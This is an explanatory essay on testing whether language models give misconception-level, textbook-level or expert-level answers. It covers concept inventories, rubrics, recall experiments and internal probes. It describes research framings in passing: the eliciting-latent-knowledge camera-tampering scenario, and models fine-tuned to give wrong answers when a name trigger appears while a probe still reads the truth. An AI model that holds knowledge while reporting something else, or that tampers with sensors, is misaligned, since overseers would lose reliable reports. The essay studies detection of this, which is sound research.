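| Question | Equal-transit story | Textbook-level account | Specialist's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pressure above the wing lower than the pressure below it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
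| Can a flat plate tilted into the wind produce lift? | No, both sides are equally long | Yes, the air bends | Yes, the air bends |
| What determines the lift of a wing with a slightly rounded back edge? | The difference in length between top and bottom | How much the air bends | The circulation, though specialists dispute which rule fixes it for such an edge |

All three accounts would get full marks on a test with only the first question. The textbook and specialist accounts score differently only on the last question.

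### Wrong options that identify the mistake

Teachers have had good tests for misconceptions for more than thirty years. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of the main ideas in a subject, with wrong options based on research into students' mistakes. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. It has 30 questions on Newtonian mechanics, each with five options. *A methodology for generating subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory* (Hull, Yasuda and Mae, 2024) explains that the inventory comes with a chart of the misconceptions it covers, such as the belief that any moving object must have a force keeping it in motion. A teacher can therefore make a good guess at which misconception led a student to a wrong answer.

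Inferring what a student believes from one answer is still a guess. One question shows a ball falling from a moving aeroplane and asks which path a person on the ground would see. The correct path curves forward. A student who picks the straight drop may believe that the ball loses its forward motion on leaving the plane, or may have missed that the observer is on the ground and described what a passenger would see. Single answers are also unstable. When a hundred students took the whole inventory twice in one week, 31% of their answers changed.

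A perfect score on the Force Concept Inventory also shows only textbook-level knowledge, because Newton's laws are introductory physics. To identify experts, a test author could use the same method one level up, asking specialists which simplifications they most often have to correct and making each one a wrong option. For wings, one wrong option would be that the Kutta condition gives the lift whatever the shape of the back edge.

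### Right choices for the wrong reason

In another question from the inventory, a car pushes a truck at constant speed, and students compare the forces the two exert on each other. The forces are equal because, by Newton's third law, objects always push on each other equally. Many students choose "equal" because the speed is constant, but that reasoning relies on the first law, which is about balanced forces on a single object. Hull and colleagues call this a false positive, meaning a right answer from someone who doesn't understand the idea being tested.

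False positives can be common. Dufresne, Leonard and Gerace (2002) compared students' answers to the first question of the original inventory with their answers to two related questions. The pattern suggested that most students who answered the first question correctly lacked deep understanding.

One remedy is to ask for a written reason and mark that as well. A two-tier test makes the reason a second multiple-choice question, which is quicker to mark. Hull and colleagues prefer subquestions, which test the same idea in a slightly different way. A useful subquestion uses a case where the faulty reasoning leads to a wrong answer. If the car and truck are speeding up, for example, the forces between them are still equal, but a student who relied on the constant speed will probably say they are not. In earlier work, Yasuda and colleagues counted a right answer as genuine only if the student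 also got its subquestions right. By that standard, false positives on four questions inflated a mid-level student's score by about 10%.

Subquestions probably work better for testing models than requests for reasons do. A model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its choice, and the model may repeat a textbook explanation that it cannot apply to a new case.

A test can also record confidence. *Two-Dimensional, Implicit Confidence Tests as a Tool for Recognizing Student Misconceptions* (Klymkowsky, Taylor and colleagues, 2006) describes a University of Colorado biology course where students could answer "A or B" when they were unsure, and lost the most points for answers that were both confident and wrong. About a fifth of the 7,561 confident answers in the 2003 exams were still wrong. The paper treats a question that draws many such answers as a sign of a misconception. With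 a model, an examiner can repeat the question instead. A model that picks the same wrong option 30 times out of 30 is not guessing, though the cause may be something other than a misconception.

### What students believe and what they think scientists believe

A student may also give the answer that earns marks without believing it. McCaskey, Dancy and Elby (2003), in *Effects on assessment caused by splits between belief and understanding*, separated belief from the expected answer by changing the instructions. Students first took the Force Concept Inventory in the normal way, then went through it again and marked two answers to each question: the one they really believed and the one they thought a scientist would give. The researchers called any difference between the two answers a split.

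Students split on many questions. Madsen, McKagan and Sayre (2013), in *Gender gap on concept inventories in physics*, report averages of 8.1 splits for women and 4.6 for men. The average woman in the study therefore thought a scientist would reject her answer on more than a quarter of the 30 questions.

The average scores for students' own answers and for the answers they attributed to scientists differed by only about 3%, or roughly one question. In the splits, then, students must mostly have swapped one wrong answer for another, or else lost about as many right answers as they gained. They took the test before their course began, so it is plausible that they knew a scientist would disagree with them but often didn't know what the scientist would say. Madsen and colleagues caution that the study was small and needs repeating.

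*Students know what physicists believe, but they don't agree* (Gray, Adams and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger study with a very different result. More than 900 students in three university courses took a survey at the start of term. It had 42 statements about physics and how to learn it, such as "I enjoy solving physics problems", with two questions under each: "What do YOU think?" and "What would a physicist say?" The students' guesses about physicists were much closer to physicists' real answers than their own opinions were, and about equally good in all three courses. But on some statements most students guessed wrong. For example, only about a quarter knew that physicists say they don't solve problems by finding an equation with the right variables and plugging in the numbers.

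Students apparently know what physicists are like better than they know physics. Asking someone for the specialist's answer helps only if they know it, and a split by itself shows only that they have two answers. In *Comparing and Contrasting Different Methods for Probing Student Epistemology and Epistemological Development*, McCaskey (2009) likewise takes a split only as a sign that the student hasn't reconciled common sense with formal physics. Courses that paid attention to reconciling the two helped students make sense of ideas that had at first seemed wrong.

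### The same question put three ways

The split task adapts easily to a language model. The model's default answer takes the place of the answer a student believes, and an examiner puts each question in three forms:

- the plain question;
- the question with "What do most people think?" added;
- the question with "What would a specialist in this field say?" added.

Each form needs its own conversation, because a model that can see its first answer may stick to it or deliberately change it. The examiner should shuffle any multiple-choice options and repeat each form several times. Someone then grades every answer for its actual level, whatever the question asked for. The main patterns are these:

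| Plain question | "Most people" | "A specialist" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | Same misconception | Expert level | The model can give the better answer but by default gives the popular one |
| Textbook level | Misconception | Expert level | The model simplifies by default |
| Expert level | Misconception | Expert level | The default answer is already good |
| Misconception | Same misconception | Same misconception | The model lacks the knowledge, or this wording doesn't bring it out |
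| Expert level | Misconception | Misconception | The added words did harm, so the examiner should try others |

The first two rows are the ones that matter for elicitation. A model that gives the expert-level answer when asked for a specialist's view must be able to produce it, unless it guessed. Repeating the question and asking subquestions can check for guessing. The fourth row is much weaker evidence, because a different prompt might still succeed.

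The "most people" form is the weakest of the three. It shows whether the model separates popular belief from its own default answer, but not what people believe. *Novice Learner and Expert Tutor* (Liu, Sonkar and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 answered 94.8% of a set of school maths questions correctly when it had to explain itself first. When GPT-4 was given a description of a misconception and asked which wrong option a student who held it would choose, it was right only 61.7% of the time. Current models are much stronger, but they are still unreliable at imitating beginners, so records of real people's answers are better wherever they exist.

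### How models do on concept inventories

Early chatbots seemed to make the same mistakes as students. One study found that ChatGPT's wrong answers often matched common misconceptions. Scores then rose quickly, and GPT-4 got more than 80% on the Force Concept Inventory. *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 54 inventories in up to 35 languages. Its scores varied widely, including 32% on a test of quantum mechanics and 95% on one about stars. Most of these inventories had circulated for years, so the models may have seen the questions and answers in training.

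Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues avoided this problem in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) by using 21 questions on relative motion that had never been online. They showed each question to three models as a screenshot, 30 times per model, in December 2025 and January 2026. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. Thinking was switched off for GPT-5.2 but not for the Gemini models. With thinking on, GPT-5.2 scored about 85%.

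Some total failures don't show in the averages. In one question, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat moves along it, and the student has to say how fast the drone seems from the boat compared with from a bridge. It seems faster from the boat, because the boat's motion adds a sideways part to the drone's velocity. About 85% of students got this right. GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that nobody could tell without knowing the speeds. Its written answers wrongly described the drone as flying partly along the river, but the physics was correct for that description. If a student gave the same answer, a teacher would suspect a misconception about velocity. More thinking barely helped on this question, but it raised GPT-5.2's score from 60% to 100% on one about a pendulum in free fall, where the error was in the physics.

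Tufino and colleagues found this only because they gave each answer separate grades for its description of the picture, its physics, and whether the chosen option followed from the reasoning. They also graded answers that chose the correct option, and some were false positives. In one, GPT-5.2's reasoning implied that water in a container sliding down a slope would tilt more steeply than the slope itself, which is impossible. It then misread the picture and ended up choosing the correct option.

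The models' errors mostly didn't match the students'. GPT-5.2 made at least one mistake on 11 of the questions, and its most common wrong option matched the students' on only four of them. On each of those four, it chose that option at most 20% of the time. A wrong option that indicates a misconception in a student therefore often has a different cause in a model, at least on this test.

Expert knowledge even caused one failure. The English translation of a question described a reference frame as "comoving", a word with a special meaning in relativity. GPT-5.2 got the question wrong 97% of the time, although 87% of students had answered the Italian original correctly. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", the model was right 80% of the time.

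In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) found more overlap using a much larger set of questions. They collected 3,202 multiple-choice questions in six areas, from maths to the humanities, each answered by at least 50 students, and gave them to Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Every question had three wrong options, so random errors would match the students' most common wrong answer a third of the time. When the models saw all the options and answered with a letter, between 49% and 59% of their errors matched. When the researchers instead scored the text of each option separately, without showing the others, 39% to 44% matched.

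The researchers also found modest correlations between the probabilities that models gave the wrong options and the shares of students who chose them (0.28 to 0.37 for letters and 0.13 to 0.18 for text). Their other measure, an alignment score, divides the share of students who chose the model's wrong option by the share who chose the most popular wrong one. Scores in the letter format were between 0.73 and 0.80, but random guessing can score nearly as high. In the researchers' own example, where 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, a model that picked among them at random would average 0.72.

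So these models' errors resembled students' mistakes, but only loosely. Some of the overlap may not come from misconceptions, since an option that is nearly right will attract both students and models. The models are also fairly weak by today's standards, and the strongest made only 435 errors in the letter format, compared with 1,781 for the smallest. A test author can use students' common mistakes as a starting list, but has to read the model's wrong answers before deciding what caused them.

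### A hundred questions, graded

Multiple choice works well for finding misconceptions, but the difference between a textbook-level and an expert-level answer often lies in what the answer includes, so it usually takes free text to see it. Suppose an examiner writes 100 questions in one field and gives them to a model with no special prompt. Before anyone sees the answers, specialists write a sheet for each question. It lists the known misconceptions and the essential points, meaning those without which the answer would mislead someone in the situation described. Graders then use this rubric:

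| Grade | Rule | Example: lift from a wing with a rounded back edge |
|---|---|---|
| Misconception | The main explanation depends on a false belief from the sheet | The air on top must catch up with the air below |
| Textbook level | No such belief, but at least one essential point is missing | The air bends, so the pressure falls on top |
| Expert level | Every essential point is there, and nothing important is wrong | Lift depends on circulation, the Kutta condition strictly needs a sharp edge, and specialists dispute what replaces it |
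| Other | A refusal, a misread question or an unrelated mistake | An answer about propellers |

The results below are invented. The model gives 8 misconceptions, 52 textbook-level answers and 40 expert-level answers, with none in the "other" row. An ordinary answer key would count both the textbook-level and expert-level answers as correct, for a score of 92%. Another model with 12 textbook-level and 80 expert-level answers would get the same score, though it would be far more useful to a specialist.

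The 40 is an estimate, because another 100 questions from the same field would have given a somewhat different number. A standard way to show the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions, with $z = 1.96$, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.4$ and $n = 100$, the interval is about 31% to 50%. For the 8 misconceptions, it is about 4% to 15%. Asking each question 30 times would give a steadier result for these 100 questions, but $n$ would still be 100 because there would be no new questions. The interval also doesn't account for grading mistakes, so two people should grade the answers independently and report how often they disagreed.

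Suppose the examiner adds "What would a specialist say?" and the expert-level answers rise from 40 to 58. The interval for 58 is about 48% to 67%, which slightly overlaps the first one. Because the questions are the same, counting the answers that changed is a better test of the gain than comparing the intervals. If 24 answers rose to expert level and 6 fell below it, the gain is 18 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 28. That is good evidence of a real improvement, though its size is uncertain.

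### Leaks, long answers and open disputes

New questions are the best protection against memorised answers. Subquestions take less work to write and also help, because the answer to a famous question doesn't settle a changed version of it. Tufino and colleagues used new questions about standard physics, which tested whether models could apply familiar ideas to unfamiliar cases. An examiner who publishes a test should hold back some questions for later models.

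Graders can also mistake length or technical vocabulary for expertise. The rubric helps because it gives credit only for listed points, but a long answer has more chances to mention one by accident. Before the real grading, an examiner can plant two answers: the equal-transit story in the style of a journal article, and a correct answer in two plain sentences. If the graders put either at the wrong level, they need clearer instructions. The examiner can also write questions whose answers depend on the expert's condition, like the one about the rounded edge. A short answer can then earn full marks, and a model doesn't lose marks for leaving out an unnecessary caveat.

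Specialists sometimes disagree on the answer. When Gray and colleagues gave their survey to 66 physics lecturers, 63% rejected the statement that they couldn't learn physics from a teacher who explains things badly, and 28% were neutral. A student who guesses that physicists would answer "neutral" there is hardly ignorant of what they think. Several specialists should therefore answer each question independently before it goes into the test. An answer they agree on can serve as the key. For disputed questions, the expert-level answer is one that describes the dispute correctly, and the examiner should report the score on those questions separately. Even a settled question may have more than one acceptable answer. One of Tufino and colleagues' questions, about orbital motion, had two, and Gemini 3 Flash favoured one while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the other. A key with only one of them would have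 made the two models appear to differ greatly in knowledge when they didn't.

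## Finding out whether the knowledge is there

Suppose a model gives a textbook-level answer to the question about a wing with a rounded back edge. It may never have learned that specialists dispute which rule fixes the circulation there. In that case, rewording the question will not help, and someone has to supply a source or train the model on new material. If the model did learn about the dispute but failed to mention it, a better prompt or more thinking may be enough. The default answer can look the same in both cases, so an examiner should find out which one applies before trying to improve it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found, for example, that a model can answer wrongly even when the correct answer is among its rare outputs, and that further training can then make it give the correct answer reliably.

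There are two ways to look for stored knowledge. A behavioural test asks the question in increasingly favourable ways to see whether the model ever answers correctly. An internal test looks for the answer in the model's activity while it processes the question.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports a behavioural test of 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For example, the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. A model may know where Oasis first played but fail to say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. A test with only the second question would suggest that the model had never learned the fact.

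Each model answered each question $q$ eight times, and another model graded the answers. If $c_q$ answers were correct and $i_q$ were incorrect, the grade for the question was

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Calderon and colleagues say that a model encodes a fact $f$ if it passes at least one of two easy tasks, and that it knows the fact if it passes all four of a set of ordinary questions:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

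Both easy tasks in $E_f$ give the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to the answer, usually about a hundred words. In one, the model completes the last sentence. In the other, it answers a question that replaces that sentence. Thinking is off so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts. The four questions in $Q_f$ come without the Wikipedia text. Two present the fact in the article's order and two in reverse, each with different wording. Together the tests sort facts into five profiles.

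| Profile | Does the model encode the fact? | Does it pass all four questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Encoding failure | No | No, even with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

The last profile is rare. It covers educated guesses, and perhaps some facts that the easy tasks missed.

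The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Thinking cut the failures to 11% or 12%. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. If thinking mainly helped models guess, the two rates should be closer.

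Larger models store more, but they don't necessarily recall a larger share of it. Across Google's Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from Wikipedia's least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Reversed questions were also harder for nearly every model, though not when the model could choose from a list. The models could apparently recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

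Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four of the others. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, it would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts and know only $0.9^4 = 66\%$, even though the tasks were equally difficult. Real results aren't independent, because a model that fails one wording of a question tends to fail the other. And even on questions in the article's order, GPT-5 directly recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. So the recall problem is real, but the figure of "a quarter to a third" comes from a strict test.

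### A hint of one token

A much smaller hint than a Wikipedia passage often works too. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it. They tested 16 open-weight models on three sets of English trivia questions, leaving out single-token answers. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Starting with a random token instead lowered accuracy in every model.

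But a hint also narrows the options. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore gave four of the models two starts for each question. One was correct, and the other was the start of a wrong answer of the same type that the model had found about equally likely. They used only questions where the correct start wasn't among the model's own likely first tokens. A model that was guessing should continue both starts with equal confidence. The four models continued the correct start more confidently on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance.

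That is clear evidence that the models recognised some of the right answers, but many could still have been guesses. A further check suggests that the models recalled many of the corrected answers rather than guessing them. Without any hint, Llama 3.1 8B got 77% of those questions right at least once when it reasoned through each one 16 times, and the 70B version got 62%. The hint can't be used to get better answers, because whoever gives it must already know the answer. But it is an easy way to test what a model has stored, and it needs only a program that lets the examiner write the start of the reply.

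Thinking can improve a model's recall without any outside hint. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated over and over. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with thinking off. The filler contains no facts, so the additional correct answers had to come from the model's stored knowledge. Real thinking helped more, partly because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer. When it made up some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

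### Looking for the answer inside the model

Behavioural tests can only find knowledge that some prompt brings out. The wider problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described it with a model that predicts what security cameras and other sensors will record. People use the predictions to choose a plan whose results look good, but some plans would tamper with the cameras so that the recording looks fine whatever happens. The model may have information about the tampering that its predicted recording doesn't show. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes the resulting question of how to train the model to report the information it has about events the cameras miss.

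EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes asking the model as the usual approach. That works only if the model's report is reliable, and in the camera example nobody can check it. The question about the wing is easier, because aerodynamicists can judge the answer. But in both cases, researchers can train a probe to read the information directly.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer its activity is a long list of numbers, $h$. The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

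$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers show the model many answers that they have already marked as correct or incorrect. They choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score is near 1 for correct answers and near 0 for incorrect ones. If the probe also separates correct from incorrect answers to questions it wasn't trained on, the activity contains information about which answers are correct.

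Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, an earlier study, used such a probe to compare what models store with what they express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs that combine a correct answer $a$ with a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$. If $S(q,a)$ is any score that the model can give an answer, then its knowledge by that score is

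$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a pair in the right order and 0 otherwise, so $K_q$ is the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly.

One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives three scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B for each of two correct and three incorrect answers, which make six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. It omits one incorrect answer from the original example.

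| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of saying "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

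When generating its own answer, the model would usually write "BMW". When it checked each answer separately, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally, and the tie counts as a failure. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. Three models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, gave 1,000 answers to every question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. On average, $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms (as in a rise from 0.50 to 0.70) with the probe than with the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The increase ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma.

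For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. For 7.2%, the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. So repeated sampling can't retrieve everything a model has stored, at least with these small models and a single wording of each question.

### Models trained to give two different answers

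Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model has stored, so it is hard to tell how much a probe has missed. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, got around this by building models whose knowledge they could measure. They fine-tuned each one to answer correctly when the name Alice was in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model learned to accept $26 + 17 = 43$ for Alice. For Bob it learned to accept 53, the correct sum with one added to its first digit. The researchers made 96 such models, from eight base models and 12 tasks.

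The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name, then used them on prompts with Bob's. Because the model's answers are true when the prompt names Alice, the probes could have learned to track either the truth or the model's output. In the middle layers, they mostly kept tracking the truth while the model gave Bob's wrong answers. In later layers, some of them followed the model's output instead, so the choice of layer matters.

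To measure the result, Mallen and colleagues used the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. This is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. They compared each probe with a floor, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and a ceiling, from a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

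The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. This test is closer to the camera problem, where people can mark only the easy cases.

The experiment shows that a model can retain a correct answer while consistently giving a wrong one, and that a simple probe can find the correct answer. It is less informative about misconceptions that a model picks up from ordinary text, because the researchers had taught this model the right answers shortly before, and a single word determined whether it gave right or wrong ones. The best probes also recovered less of the gap in the harder test when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights (69%) than when they trained only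 a small added set in the same group of models (76%).

### What a probe's success can mean

A probe is itself trained, so it may learn the task instead of reading the model's knowledge. If most wrong answers are short, for instance, a probe can do well by detecting length. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a similar case when they asked small models to write out the conclusions of logical arguments. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

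A probe may also be detecting how hard the question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on one model's activity to predict whether another model would answer correctly. On complete sets of questions, these usually did about as well as probes trained on the answering model's own activity. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other was wrong. On those questions, probes trained on the answering model did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

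These findings count heavily against the claim that a model has special insight into whether it will be right. They count less against *Inside-Out*, where the probe had to choose between answers to the same question. Those answers were all names of the same kind, so the probe couldn't use the question's difficulty or the type of answer to tell them apart. It might still have learned what a likely manufacturer or author looks like from its roughly 2,000 training questions, but it could hardly have learned from them that the B58 in this question is a bus.

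Even when a probe finds a genuine signal, detecting it may not require access to the inside of the model. Villuri and colleagues gave a model with 0.6 billion weights 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each one followed. It answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96 on the scale where guessing gets 0.5, but the model's output probabilities contained most of that information. The model answers yes whenever its raw score for "yes" exceeds its raw score for "no". The difference was positive for all 1,200 conclusions but larger for the valid ones, and it alone separated them with a score of 0.89. Requiring a difference of about 2.9 instead of zero raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the probe scored only about 0.01 higher than this difference did.

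This fault can't account for the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the answers in the same order, and $K$ depends only on the order. But it can make a model's confirmation misleading. A model that answers yes when asked whether the Kutta condition strictly needs a sharp edge may answer yes to everything, so an examiner needs equal numbers of true and false statements. If the program shows token probabilities, the examiner should compare those too.

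Comparing a probe with the output probabilities also helps in deciding what to do next. If both separate right answers from wrong ones, an ordinary user can get at the knowledge. If only the probe does, getting the answer may require access to the model's activity. If neither does, that access is unlikely to help. Villuri and colleagues saw this last pattern when a small model had to follow four to six moves on a grid without writing anything down. The probe scored 0.58 and the output probabilities 0.54, little better than guessing.

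Calderon and colleagues offer another explanation for hidden knowledge, which is that the model may be able to recall it in some contexts but not others. *Inside-Out* used only one wording per question, so when 1,000 attempts failed to produce the answer, another prompt might still have worked. Sok and colleagues' results make this plausible. When the correct start wasn't among the likely first tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, the hint still corrected 40% of the errors. A direct test would be to give the model the text that leads up to each answer for the 9% of questions where the right answer never appeared.

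For someone who wants expert-level answers, this disagreement matters less than it may seem, because most people can only run behavioural tests. Companies don't usually let customers see the internal activity of their best models. Behavioural tests will find most of what a model knows if Calderon and colleagues are right, but otherwise some answers will stay out of reach however well the examiner asks.

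### From short facts to expert answers

Both main studies used questions with short answers, such as names or dates. An expert-level answer is harder to store and recall because it combines several facts with a judgement about which ones matter. A model could have every fact about the Kutta condition and still fail to identify that a rounded edge makes the condition's limits relevant. Nobody has shown that the 95% to 98% figure applies to this kind of knowledge.

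Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, come a little closer with 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. They told 32 models to give every answer they remembered from reputable sources and to note the disagreement. Kimi K3 did best, giving at least one of the published answers on about 98% of the questions but the full set on only 52%. For Mother Teresa's date of birth, 18 models gave both 26 and 27 August 1910, usually explaining that she was baptised on the 27th. No model gave both 1974 and 1976 for the founding of Grameen Bank.

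Turning thinking on raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers from about 31% to 45%. The model had no outside source to consult, so it must already have had some of the missing answers. For the rest, we can't tell from the test whether the model lacked the second answer or failed to recall it. Not every item is a dispute that a specialist would mention, either. One item is about how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a bill at its first reading. Reports differ between 78 and 80 because the count was corrected, and an expert would give only the corrected number.

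An examiner can adapt these methods to the 100 questions from the previous section, 40 of which the invented model answered at expert level by default. For the other 60, the examiner could try several conditions:

- asking what a specialist would say;
- turning thinking on, or allowing more of it;
- giving the opening of a specialist article on the subject, cut off before the first essential point.

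The article is the equivalent of Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia text. For the wing, it might describe experiments on rounded edges and end before mentioning circulation. If the article contains an essential point, the model can copy it, and the test no longer shows whether the model already knew it. Fine-tuning, which has its own section, makes it even harder to separate elicitation from teaching.

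The examiner can also ask the model to choose between the missing point and a false one that sounds equally expert. If the model consistently chooses correctly, other prompts are worth trying, though choosing correctly doesn't make an answer expert-level. Choosing no better than chance suggests that the model needs a source.

Suppose 36 of the 60 questions get an expert-level answer under at least one condition. With the 40 the model already answered well, the best score known to be reachable is 76. The model may never have learned what it needs to answer the other 24, or it may have learned it but no condition brought it out.

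Counting a question as reachable after a single success would make the 76 unreliable. If a poor answer has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one in ten attempts will pass about 40% of the time, so about 24 of the 60 questions would look reachable by luck alone. Under Calderon and colleagues' rule, which requires more than half of eight answers to be correct, the same 5% chance would produce a false success about once in 65,000 cases. The rule doesn't protect against a grader who makes the same mistake every time.

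### How much of the gap a method closes

With a default score and a reachable score, the examiner can say how well a method works on this model. The recovered share is the part of the known gap that the method closes:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{default score}}{\text{best score known to be reachable} - \text{default score}}$$

It has the same form as Mallen and colleagues' measure, with the default score as the floor. In the example, asking what a specialist would say raised the number of expert-level answers from 40 to 58, so the recovered share is

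$$\frac{58 - 40}{76 - 40} = \frac{18}{36} = 50\%$$

A score of 58 out of 100 reflects both what the model doesn't know and what it knows but didn't say. The recovered share is about the second. It also allows a rough comparison between a strong model and a weak one, because each is measured against its own reachable score.

The 76 is only the best score anyone has found so far. If a better prompt later raised it to 88, the same gain of 18 would count as a recovered share of only 37.5%, though the method hadn't changed. An examiner who tries few conditions will therefore make every method look good, and should report which conditions went into the reachable score.

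The share is also uncertain because the 95% interval for the 18-point gain was roughly 8 to 28 points, which corresponds to a recovered share between 22% and 78%, even if the 76 were exact. The share is also net of losses, since the specialist prompt brought 24 of the 36 reachable questions (two thirds) up to expert level but spoiled 6 answers that had been good. Someone who could tell in advance which questions needed the prompt would recover more than 50%.

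When the gap between the floor and the ceiling is small, the recovered share means very little. One of Mallen and colleagues' tasks asked whether a city was the capital of its region, where the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. In the harder test, the methods' recovered shares on that task ranged from −93% to −843%. In such cases, it is better to report the scores themselves.

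## Asking for the expert answer in the prompt

Rewording a question takes almost no effort, so people usually try it first when a model gives a textbook-level answer. In the invented example above, asking what a specialist would say closed half of the known gap. Real prompts vary widely in how well they work, and some of the most popular ones make an answer sound more expert without making it more correct. Experiments on people help explain the difference, because psychologists can check that someone has the knowledge before testing what leads them to use it.

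### What a hint does for people

In 1980, Gick and Holyoak published experiments built on a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has a tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that they are strong only where they meet. Without help, fewer than one student in ten thought of this.

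In one experiment, 27 students first memorised three stories for what they believed was a memory test. One was about a general who can't send a whole army down a single mined road to capture a fortress, and so splits it into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same moment. The other two stories were unrelated to the doctor's problem. Gick and Holyoak then gave everyone the doctor's problem and told 12 of the students that one of the stories might contain a hint. Eleven of the 12 solved it. Only 3 of the other 15 did, and two of those gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups recalled similar amounts of the general's story, about 32 and 34 of its 43 points.

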